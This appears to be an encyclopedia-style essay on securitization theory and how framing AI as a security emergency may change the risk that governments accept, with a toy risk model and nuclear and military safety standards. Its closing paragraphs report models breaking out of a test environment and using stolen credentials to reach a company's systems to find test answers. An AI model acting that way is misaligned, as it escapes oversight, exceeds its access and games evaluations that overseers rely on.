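# The securitization of AI and its effect on how much risk governments accept

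## What securitization theory says

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival that justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from the study of international relations. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave it its standard form. Buzan and Wæver worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, so scholars call them and their followers the Copenhagen School. Researchers have applied the theory to terrorism, migration, disease and climate change, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI).

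Scientists, officials and investors have all described AI as a matter of survival, though they often disagree about what threatens whom. Emergency framing, which means presenting a choice as urgent and a matter of survival, can loosen the rules that bind a government. Some of those rules exist to catch dangers, including those from AI itself. The theory therefore raises the practical question of whether emergency framing makes governments accept larger risks of catastrophe than they otherwise would.

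### The parts of an emergency

Most earlier security scholars took threats, such as an army on the border, as given and studied the use of force against them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a security issue. Neither the size of a danger nor the involvement of soldiers is enough to decide this. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars since September 2001. In an interview with Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, then the country's foreign ministry, Buzan called Denmark's dispatch of peacekeepers to Bosnia normal politics, as opposed to what Wæver calls "panic politics", because nobody was claiming that Denmark would otherwise disappear.

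One case illustrates every part of the theory. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and King Fahd of Saudi Arabia concluded that the Iraqi army threatened his kingdom's existence. He wanted American troops to defend it, but according to *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (Wertman and Kaunert, 2022), he first needed a fatwa, a ruling in Islamic law, from the Saudi religious establishment. The clerics issued it, and half a million American soldiers entered the country.

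In the theory's vocabulary, King Fahd was the *securitizing actor*, the one who declares an existential threat. The kingdom was the *referent object*, which is what the speaker says is in danger and has a right to survive. A referent object can also be a regime, an industry, a religious community, a local species or all of humanity. The clerics were the *audience*, whose acceptance the king needed. Letting in a foreign army was the *exceptional measure*, an action outside normal rules and procedures. Fahd's appeal to the clerics was a *securitizing move*, a statement that presents something as an existential threat. It became a securitization only because the clerics accepted it. If they had refused, the move would have failed, no matter how real the Iraqi threat was.

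Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde took the mechanism from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use sentences to do things as well as to describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Similarly, they argue, a speaker who calls something an existential threat claims a right to handle it by special means.

### Where the theorists disagree

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq pointed out in 2005 that the comparison with a wedding contains a contradiction. Saying the words can't be enough on its own if an audience also has to agree. If the audience's agreement is needed, the words are only an attempt at persuasion, and whether they succeed depends on who speaks, to whom and when.

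Other critics doubt that securitization requires speech. They study practices, meaning the routines, databases and regulations through which officials handle an issue as a security matter. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) collects several examples. Police officers, border guards and intelligence officers came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one continuous problem. Shared European Union databases helped to turn some of the people who ran them into security professionals. Quite ordinary laws created zones in airports for holding travellers, a fairly drastic measure. The paper proposes studying words and practices together, and Balzacq (2018) later wrote that neither a return to language nor a turn to practices would revive the theory on its own. A classification rule or a defence contract can make AI a security matter without any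 speech about survival, so a scholar who reads only speeches will miss the change.

The 1998 book says little about who belongs to the audience or what counts as acceptance. This is awkward in cases such as Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, who take the case from the scholar Paul Roe, use it to distinguish moral support from a formal mandate. They use the term "enabling audience" for whoever empowers the leader to act.

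Mark Salter divides audiences into four settings (elite, technocratic, scientific and popular), each with its own standards of persuasion. His test case is Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal data for signs of terrorism. By his account, the defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee supported it in 2003, but it failed because the Senate, which he counts as the popular setting, rejected it. Wertman and Kaunert object that one could keep adding settings, and that the list does not show whose refusal would stop a policy. They propose that an audience has power when either the law requires its consent or the leader believes that the policy cannot go ahead politically without it.

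That approach seems more useful for AI, where the possible audiences include voters, legislators, security officials and the firms that own the models. A classified programme may need the agreement of only a few committee members and two or three companies. We might then learn almost nothing from public opinion about whether a securitizing move worked.

The last dispute is over whether measures must break rules to count. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, shows that the 1998 book gives two answers within a couple of pages. In one passage securitization consists of an existential threat, emergency action and "breaking free of rules". In another, the book's authors say that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, so long as the argument for the threat gains enough resonance to make one legitimate. Floyd also finds the usual picture of an emergency, a ruler who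 suspends the law, out of date for liberal democracies. There the exception normally takes a legal form:

- legislators pass new laws for the emergency;
- they grant the government new emergency powers; or
- the government turns its existing security apparatus on a problem that it had not handled before.

Under Floyd's own test, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person (or someone acting on their instructions) then changes their behaviour, and they justify the change by citing that threat. The measures can be routine rather than exceptional, and the threat can be to welfare and fall well short of threatening survival.

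She also drops the requirement that an audience accept the securitizing move. She argues that such a move is either a warning to an aggressor or a promise to protect someone, and that acceptance neither guarantees securitization nor is necessary for it. If an aggressor heeds the warning and backs down, nobody has to act, so there is no securitization even though the warning worked. If the people who hear the promise reject it, the government may still go ahead. Wertman and Kaunert side with critics who call this a selective reading of the Copenhagen School, and they insist that some audience's approval is always essential.

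Floyd is right that governments act without consulting the people they claim to protect. But her definition is less useful for studying risk. If every policy counts once an official sincerely calls it security, a new reporting form and a waived safety test fall into the same category, even though only the waived test matters for risk. Her requirement of a stated justification is worth keeping, because without it a scholar may conclude that security language led to policies a government would have adopted anyway.

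### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Officials can talk about danger without declaring an emergency. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, a study of climate change, Corry (2012) distinguished talk of threats from talk of risks. Threats are direct causes of harm, such as a hostile army, while risks are conditions that make harm possible, such as weak dykes around a low-lying city. Talk of risks favours long-term precaution over emergency action. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) used the distinction to compare national policies in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapted a three-way version from Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues for *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which coded twenty-five American texts on AI. The first three rows below follow that version. Except for its entry on ordinary politics,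 the last row draws on the lists of typical actors in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023).

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that officials can measure and adjust |
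| What the plan aims at | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best overall balance of costs and benefits |
| What it justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs against other goods |
| Who typically takes charge | Soldiers and police | Risk scientists, risk managers, insurers | The usual ministries and interest groups |

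Theorists disagree about how risk politics relates to securitization. Corry treats risk politics as separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Mees and Surian, following earlier work on climate, place both on one scale, with risk as the milder form. Floyd objects to classifying cases this way at all, because it lets the scholar decide whether officials are "doing" security when the officials may have a clear view of their own. For AI, Corry's separation is more practical. An official who presents AI as a danger to manage may choose differently from one who presents it as an enemy to beat, and researchers can't test that if they count both as securitization from the start.

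A single government can use several framings at once. Mees and Surian read nineteen Dutch policy documents on adapting to climate change and interviewed seven policymakers and experts. They found risk-based framing in the plans for floods but little in the plans for heat and drought. The Dutch case also shows that large measures can be supported without an emergency, since flood protection in the Netherlands has its own law, fund and commissioner.

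Risk-based framing has faults, however. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, studied four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and found that risk-based framing turned political choices into technical ones. Experts took over and urgency was low, which the researchers think may have held back the bigger changes the cities needed. A government that managed the risks of AI in the same calm way could act too slowly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still prefer risk-based framing for AI, because they expect it to last longer and fit better with international agreements.

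Some measures don't need any security language. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to what drug and aircraft makers already do. But they think AI would probably have to be securitized before a government could register, monitor and control every model above some level of capability.

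### Three claims that all call AI existential

The referent object is usually a nation. Buzan and Waever, the theory's two founders, repeat its explanation for this in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009). States and similar groups find it easy to cast each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect all of humanity struggles to find an audience. Buzan and Waever call security framing above the level of states *macrosecuritization*. For AI, this means presenting humanity as in need of protection, whereas *national securitization* presents the nation as in need of protection, usually from a rival. The two often conflict, and Nathan Sears, who studied past attempts at macrosecuritization, blames great-power rivalry for most of the failures to protect humanity.

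"AI is an existential threat" can therefore mean quite different things.

**AI itself threatens humanity.** The best-known version is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, which also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat-based macrosecuritization. That is debatable, because the statement is worded in terms of risk and includes no enemy or particular measure. They classify the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, as risk-based, although those also mention existential risk to humanity. Either way, the measures that follow are shared between countries: joint safety research, international rules, and limits on the most capable systems wherever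 they are. Being ahead of other countries does not help much, because a system that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it.

**A rival's lead in AI threatens the nation.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made this case in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the "free world", represented by the United States, needs protection, mainly from China. The natural measures are to develop AI quickly, put it to military use, keep the work secret, and keep chips and models away from the rival. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that, in the extreme case, a state that fears falling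 behind for good might attack its rival's data centres.

**AI in the wrong hands threatens the state or regime.** The danger is a terrorist who gets help with a biological weapon, or a criminal group that can shut down a power grid. The measures restrict access. They include safeguards on the biological information available from models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and, at the extreme, mass surveillance to catch people building something destructive. Rival governments could adopt many of these without trusting each other, because every state wants to keep its monopoly on force. If the referent object is a regime, though, it may see its own citizens as the threat, and the same logic then supports censorship.

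The claims differ most sharply over pace. Someone who fears AI itself may see three more months of safety testing as protection, while someone who fears losing a race may see a three-month advantage for China. The claims hardly conflict over some other measures. For example, guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) keeps it from both China and terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how the speaker frames the threat and which measures follow. That holds for guarding weights, but much less well for deciding whether to wait for more testing.

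Different claims about a threat can justify the same measure, so one cannot infer the fear behind a measure from the measure alone. An official who announces tighter security at AI laboratories may be worried about China, bioterrorists or a runaway AI system, and may not say which.

### From words to accepted risk

Accepted risk is the chance of serious harm that a decision-maker takes on, knowingly or not, by choosing an action. Anyone who argues that security framing has raised the risk that a government accepts from AI has to show four things:

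1. **Official language.** People with authority made a securitizing move.
2. **Audience acceptance.** Those whose consent they needed agreed.
3. **Measures taken.** The government then did something outside its normal rules, and did it for the stated reason.
4. **A change in accepted risk.** The chance of serious harm ended up higher than it would have been under the policy that the government would otherwise have chosen.

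Evidence of the language officials use is easy to collect, which is probably why there is so much of it. It shows what officials argued but not who accepted it. The Pentagon's data project, for example, had powerful sponsors and still lost in the Senate. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka add that scholars have mostly picked cases where securitization succeeded, which makes success look more common than it is.

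Acceptance does not guarantee action either. Mees and Surian note that governments have not widely adopted stringent climate policies despite growing awareness of the threat, and that some scholars therefore doubt that climate change was ever securitized. Governments can also take drastic measures without public acceptance, as Blair did when he went to war, so such measures do not prove that the public wanted them.

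It is hard to tell whether talk of a security threat caused a particular measure. Governments restrict exports for commercial reasons as well as security ones, and they keep secrets out of habit. When an official talks about survival and an unusual policy follows, the talk may have produced the policy, or it may only have helped present a decision already made. Floyd's demand for a stated justification helps, but that justification is still weak evidence, because she herself warns that officials can be insincere and can invoke a threat for status or money.

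Securitization theory doesn't help with the hardest step, from measures to risk, because by design it leaves aside how large a danger really is. Wertman and Kaunert even say that no one can completely verify whether a threat is "real". But a claim about how much risk a government accepts requires judging the size of the danger and comparing it with what it would have been under a policy that nobody carried out. Exceptional measures can also raise risk, lower it, or do both at once. King Fahd's decision to admit American troops made an Iraqi invasion much less likely, but it gave his Islamist opponents, including Osama bin Laden, a lasting grievance. Similarly, a crash programme to build advanced AI might reduce the danger from a rival while increasing the danger from the AI itself.

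## How an emergency can raise the risk a government accepts

Whether a crash programme in AI is worthwhile depends on how the danger of falling behind a rival compares with the danger of rushing and building something that goes badly wrong. Framing AI as an emergency can change how officials judge both dangers.

### A simple model of the trade

The model here is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. A government chooses between racing to build advanced AI and going more slowly. Racing adds a chance P of a catastrophe that would cost C. It also cuts the chance of losing to the rival by Q, and losing would cost R. The expected harm from racing is P × C and the expected benefit is Q × R, so racing looks worthwhile as long as:

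P < Q × R ÷ C

The right-hand side is the largest added chance of catastrophe that the government would accept to reduce its chance of losing. Suppose racing cuts the chance of losing by 20 percentage points, say from 50% to 30%. If losing would be 1% as bad as the catastrophe, the government would accept at most a 0.2% added chance of catastrophe. If losing would be half as bad, the limit is 10%, and if the two would be equally bad, it is 20%. The table adds a smaller and a larger value of Q.

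| Racing cuts the chance of losing by | Ceiling if losing is 1% as bad as catastrophe | Ceiling if half as bad | Ceiling if equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.05% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20 points | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |
| 50 points | 0.5% | 25% | 50% |

Two officials who agree on every technical fact about AI can still differ a hundredfold in the risk they would accept, because they disagree about how bad it would be if a rival developed it first.

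P includes only the risk that racing adds. If the rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, some of the danger exists whatever the government does, so P is smaller than the total chance of a catastrophe.

### Where the emergency comes in

Emergency framing affects R most directly, because a securitizing move about a rival is more or less the claim that R is enormous. Losing a technological lead normally costs a country money and influence. Once officials describe the same event as the end of the nation, R rises close to C. With Q at 20 points, the ceiling on accepted risk then rises from 0.2% towards 20%.

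Urgency makes Q, the benefit of moving faster, appear larger. If this year's decision settles the outcome for good, acting quickly seems to matter a great deal. Nobody can observe Q, because that would require knowing what would have happened at a slower pace, so an official who exaggerates it is unlikely to be corrected.

C depends on the referent object. An AI catastrophe might kill people in many countries, but a government that sets out to protect the nation may not count foreigners' deaths. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If a disaster would kill people everywhere at the same rate, and American officials count only American deaths, C shrinks to a twenty-fifth. The harm from losing to China stays the same, so the ceiling rises from 0.2% to 5%, even if officials' views of AI and China don't change.

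Secrecy can lower officials' estimate of P without changing the ceiling they compare it with. Fewer outsiders look for faults in a classified programme, and in an emergency a colleague who keeps raising doubts can seem disloyal. Officials then hear fewer reasons to worry and may take this as a sign that the risk is lower.

When a government waives a safety test, the actual probability of harm rises, and officials don't know by how much. The test would have found faults that engineers could fix and given officials an idea of how many remained.

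These effects multiply. A government that starts with Q at 10 points and believes losing would be a tenth as bad as catastrophe has a ceiling of 1%. If emergency framing doubles R, doubles the believed Q and halves C, the ceiling rises to 8%. If secrecy also hides half the true risk, the government could accept a 16% chance of catastrophe while believing it had accepted 8%.

When a government inflates R or Q, it knowingly accepts more risk, and a historian might later find the reasoning in its files. Sidelining critics or skipping tests also adds risk, but the government doesn't know about it and may first learn of it from an accident.

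An emergency can also lower the risk a government accepts. Macrosecuritization, which presents humanity as in danger, puts foreigners back into C. Someone who thinks AI itself is the emergency will also estimate P to be higher and will want to go more slowly. So the model predicts that governments will accept more risk when the emergency is about a rival, but not in response to every kind of alarm about AI.

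### Gambling to avoid a loss

The model assumes that officials weigh costs by their probabilities, which people often fail to do. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose under risk. In one experiment, people chose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and running an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200 pounds, yet 92% chose it. When the same sums were winnings, 80% preferred the certain 3,000. According to the theory, people chose this way because they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and will take poor gambles to escape a loss.

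An official who believes the country will certainly lose to its rival without drastic action is in much the same position as the people facing the certain loss. Prospect theory predicts that such an official may race even when P is above the ceiling. Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon later argued that many psychological biases favour hawks over doves.

This prediction depends on the reference point, and officials can choose different ones. Someone who treats America's present lead in AI as normal will see its disappearance as a loss, while someone who expected the two countries to end up level will not, and so will have no reason to gamble. The pattern also reverses for small chances of a large loss. In another of the 1979 experiments, 83% of people preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, which is roughly why people buy insurance.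 If the catastrophe seems like a similarly remote possibility, the theory could predict too much caution. The participants were also individuals making hypothetical choices with known odds, whereas governments decide in committees and nobody knows the odds. Prospect theory gives some reason to expect governments to gamble when defeat seems nearly certain, but little indication of how much risk they would accept.

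### Limits from the nuclear age

Engineers have an older way to control such trade-offs. They set a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act, before anyone argues about a particular project. Risks below the threshold may be left as they are. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, April 2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race is weakening these thresholds. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies.

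Khlaaf and West's model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project and believed that President Truman was right to use atomic bombs against Japan. Khlaaf and West point out that he lived through a real arms race and still wanted limits on risk that reflected public values.

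Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed two numbers. The upper bound was one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the level of risk that people normally accept in everyday life. The design target was one death a year for every 100 million, about a hundredth of the lowest risk from natural hazards. The wide gap left room for errors in the estimates. (His abstract also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, but one in 100 million is 0.01 per million. Khlaaf and West repeat the slip.)

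The ceilings in the model look very high next to these figures. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.2% chance of it exposes each person to as much risk as twenty years at Starr's upper bound, and a 20% chance to as much as two thousand years.

Khlaaf and West also use Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, each further day of disability for the same person counts as worse than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. A societal scale measures the total harm, and engineers now use "societal risk" to mean the chance of a single event with many deaths. Starr thought that democracies use a mixture of both scales, while autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal one to preserve the regime. He also thought that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to estimate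 the risk, and that elected bodies and regulators, informed by public attitudes, decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

That objection is reasonable, because a firm that sells a system benefits from a lenient limit. The distinction between the scales is less useful for the worst outcomes, since a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody is also a one-in-ten chance of killing each person, which is intolerable on either scale. Special concern about mass deaths is not a sign of autocracy either. In 1980, an advisory committee to the American nuclear regulator proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once.

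That proposal comes from *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2025. This history fits poorly with Khlaaf and West's account, in which researchers devised risk analysis at the height of the Cold War and broad democratic deliberation then settled the limits. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. Regulators made cautious assumptions and relied on several layers of defence. They had no method for calculating the overall risk from ordinary American reactors until 1975, so for two decades they approved plants without saying how much risk they were accepting.

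The deliberation followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The advisory committee drew up trial goals, and an industry association, a reactor company and Starr proposed alternatives. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public-interest groups, and in 1982 it asked for public comment. In 1983 it adopted, for trial, a policy that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths expected in the wider area.

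So the public did get a say, but only after an accident and nearly thirty years after the law. This supports Khlaaf and West's view that deliberation about limits is possible, but not the idea that the United States kept to agreed thresholds while it raced the Soviet Union. However, the NRC history attributes the early lack of numbers to limited knowledge, not to the race. Starr was also less clearly a champion of public control than Khlaaf and West suggest. His 1981 proposal relied heavily on the owners' financial interest in protecting an expensive plant. The regulator would add requirements for things that protect only the public, such as containment buildings.

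*Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Starr, 1969) tried to estimate from accident statistics how much risk people accept, and warned that "authorities or dogma" could distort public acceptance of risks people do not choose. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes Starr's finding that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefits, "real or imagined". If that were right, a government that persuaded people to expect twice the benefit could get them to accept about eight times the risk.

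Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data, however, and found that accepted risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary risks and the sixth power for involuntary ones. The second result rested on three data points. They concluded that no simple formula was likely to hold. It is still plausible that people accept more risk when leaders promise greater benefits, but Starr's figures can't show how much more.

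### The military standard

The American armed forces have their own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which Khlaaf and West say defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Its most recent revision, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), calls for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk from the rest. Engineers grade each hazard for severity and probability, then look up the combination in a table. Briefing slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) show that a catastrophic hazard is a "high" risk if it is frequent, "serious" if it is remote and "medium" if it is improbable.

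The grade determines who may accept the risk. Under the policy in force when the Pentagon issued this edition in 2012, a service's top acquisition executive had to approve a high risk, according to another set of NDIA slides. A more junior executive could accept a serious risk, and the programme manager could accept a medium or low one. Since 2007 the Pentagon has required somebody to accept a risk before people or equipment are exposed to it.

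This may work well for aircraft and ammunition, but it is poorly suited to tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with enormous losses. The most severe category NDIA lists starts at a single death, so a fault that could kill one mechanic gets the same severity grade as one that could kill a million people. If engineers judge either fault improbable, the manager whose programme would suffer from a delay can accept the risk. Services can tailor the definitions with formal approval, but applying the standard to AI as written would not put a strict limit on catastrophic risk.

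Officials inside the Pentagon accept the risks without democratic deliberation. Defence engineers also have their own reasons for wanting changes. According to NDIA, a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by 2024 and was considering a new edition. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from the defence information centre DSIAC, warned that current safety requirements were "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems". A departure from the old rules might therefore be an attempt to fix them.

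### Has race talk weakened the limits?

Khlaaf and West's most detailed evidence is about how AI companies use engineering terms. They accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms but changing their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Someone must first set the limit on acceptable risk, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to help set the limit.

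Other companies promise that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define a catastrophe or give a probability. By contrast, the strictest industrial safety level that Khlaaf and West reproduce allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

They also describe Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group assigned to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. They say it tested general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and that it ended with the creation of a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They think such general tests are about as informative as certifying every type of aircraft with one exam.

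All this is good evidence that nobody has set proper limits for military AI, but much weaker evidence that talk of an AI race lowered any limits. To document that talk, Khlaaf and West rely largely on opinion articles and interviews in which executives and analysts urge the United States to stay ahead of China. They don't identify a limit that was lowered after such talk began. They even say that governments have never agreed on risk thresholds for AI, so there was no agreed threshold to lower.

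The charge makes more sense as a claim that the Pentagon exempts AI from limits it imposes on other equipment. To establish that, one would want evidence that an official waived a required test for an AI system, and a record showing that the reason was competition with China. The companies' commercial interests are an obvious alternative explanation, since a firm might well prefer vague promises to numerical limits even if China had no AI industry.

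Khlaaf and West are least convincing when they treat the fear that AI could destroy humanity as speculation that helps companies speed up military adoption. Some executives do combine this fear with an argument against slowing down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" from AI and also argued that a pause would hand power to adversaries. But on its own, fear of extinction raises C and the estimate of P, which makes racing less attractive. It supports racing only when combined with the belief that someone more careless would otherwise get there first.

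Khlaaf and West object on technical grounds that nobody can verify claims about such risks, so engineers can't test a system against them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem with sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. It left them out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risks, but it still intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low. That seems better than dismissing whatever is hard to measure. Khlaaf and West also say that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data, but progress in AI has made that claim outdated.

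The main argument does not depend on any of this. It is dangerous for officials to approve AI systems without firm limits when the worst outcome is a mistaken air strike, and more dangerous when the worst outcome is losing control of the AI.

### When accepting more risk is the right choice

A government may be right to accept more risk. If losing to the rival would be half as bad as the catastrophe, and speed cuts the chance of losing by 20 percentage points, then 10% is the correct ceiling, and a government that insisted on 0.2% would fail to protect its citizens. Officials who warn of an emergency may be correcting an estimate of R that was complacently low, just as King Fahd may have been right about the Iraqi army in 1990.

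In March 2026, the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarised a Harvard student debate on whether the Trump administration's AI strategy, including a Pentagon memo from that January on speeding up military AI, was enough to safeguard national security. The team in favour argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk and that being first was the best deterrent. They preferred an imperfect strategy now to a perfect one later because they thought the country could not risk waiting for proper legislation. Leopold Aschenbrenner also argues for an American lead, and adds that it could leave time for safety work.

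This objection is valid but limited. It means that critics of emergency framing can't rely on a rise in accepted risk alone. They have to show that the framing made someone's estimates less accurate.

For R, that partly depends on what "catastrophe" means. If it means an accident that kills several thousand people, losing a contest with a hostile great power could easily be worse, and the ceiling might be high. If it means human extinction, a ceiling of 20% requires believing that life under the rival's dominance would be as bad as everyone's death. That belief is very hard to defend, because people living under a bad government may one day get a better one. Officials who call both outcomes "existential" obscure this difference.

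### Whether speed buys security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, published *Mutually Assured Deregulation* in August 2025 to test whether giving up regulation for speed makes a country safer. Abiri calls this doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". Its supporters have to assume that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies enough to matter, and that winning the race brings more security than danger.

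Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. By February 2025, the gap was 1.7%. Over 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and more than ten times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, the open release of many models, and researchers taking their know-how to new jobs.

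These figures may soon be out of date because the field moves fast, and gaps on a test shrink when every model gets close to full marks. A lead of a few months might also matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research. Still, the evidence weakens the claim that one sprint can settle the contest for good. It bears on R as well as Q, because if leads don't last, whoever falls behind may be able to catch up.

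Abiri's argument that regulation causes little delay is weaker, though some of the examples are encouraging. The American drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. In Britain, companies that tried out financial products under the regulator's supervision got to market faster. These cases show that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, but they don't show that review causes no delay. Abiri also reports that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, which undermines the common claim that Chinese companies face no restraints. But six months is a long delay if leads in AI last only months.

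The last assumption matters most for how much risk a government accepts. If capabilities spread quickly and a country rushes out a dangerous system, its rival or a terrorist group may soon have the same capability. Abiri expects the harm to begin with disinformation and cyberattacks, then extend to biological weapons and eventually to AI that nobody can control. The students who argued against the American strategy similarly said that speed alone doesn't produce security, and that improving models could outpace the institutions that are supposed to govern them. Both teams accepted that fast development was crucial, and the debate ended without a consensus.

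The rival's reaction can also reduce Q. Suppose two governments each calculate that racing will cut their chance of losing by 20 points, and each accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe in return. Each assumes that the other's pace will stay the same. If both speed up equally, each is about as likely to lose as before, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 19% (assuming that the two risks are independent). Abiri's paper takes its title from this situation. A supporter of racing can reply that the rival will speed up anyway, so holding back would raise a government's chance of losing. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether the rival would slow down if the other side did, and talk of a struggle for survival makes that harder to find out.

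Governments also have options between racing and stopping, and much of the time they are deciding whether to run one more test. Suppose a test takes two weeks and the delay raises the chance of losing to a rival by 0.2 percentage points. If losing is half as bad as catastrophe, the delay is as bad as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the test is worth running if it removes more risk than that. Even an official who thinks losing is as bad as catastrophe should run any test that lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 points. A government can therefore take its rival seriously and still do a good deal of testing. Under the Regulation Sacrifice, every month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring, which rules out such tests.

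## Arguments that security framing can make AI safer

Some people who want safer AI welcome security framing because they doubt that governments will restrain AI before fearing for their own survival. Security policy can slow a technology down through locks, inspections, embargoes and threats, whereas critics of emergency framing assume that a frightened government will hurry.

### National measures that protect other countries

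Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national securitization and macrosecuritization often conflict but can also operate together. The linkage is positive when a measure that a state takes to protect itself also makes the rest of the world safer, and negative when the measure makes the rest of the world less safe.

Guarding model weights is an example of positive linkage, in which a security measure also makes AI safer. A government may do it only to keep a model away from China. But anyone who steals the weights can also remove the model's safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it, which is dangerous for every country. Theft also wipes out the leader's lead, which leaves less time for testing.

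Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. A state that requires this screening to protect its own citizens from terrorists also protects foreigners, since an engineered virus would spread across borders.

A government can also hold back a dangerous model directly. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with American export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. Export controls exist to protect the United States, but here they restrained American companies, and much faster than new legislation could have.

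This kind of restraint has a large gap, though, because limits on release do nothing during internal testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during such testing, two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Nolan also says that the administration restricted models with few rules and little transparency, so outsiders could hardly tell which dangers officials had in mind.

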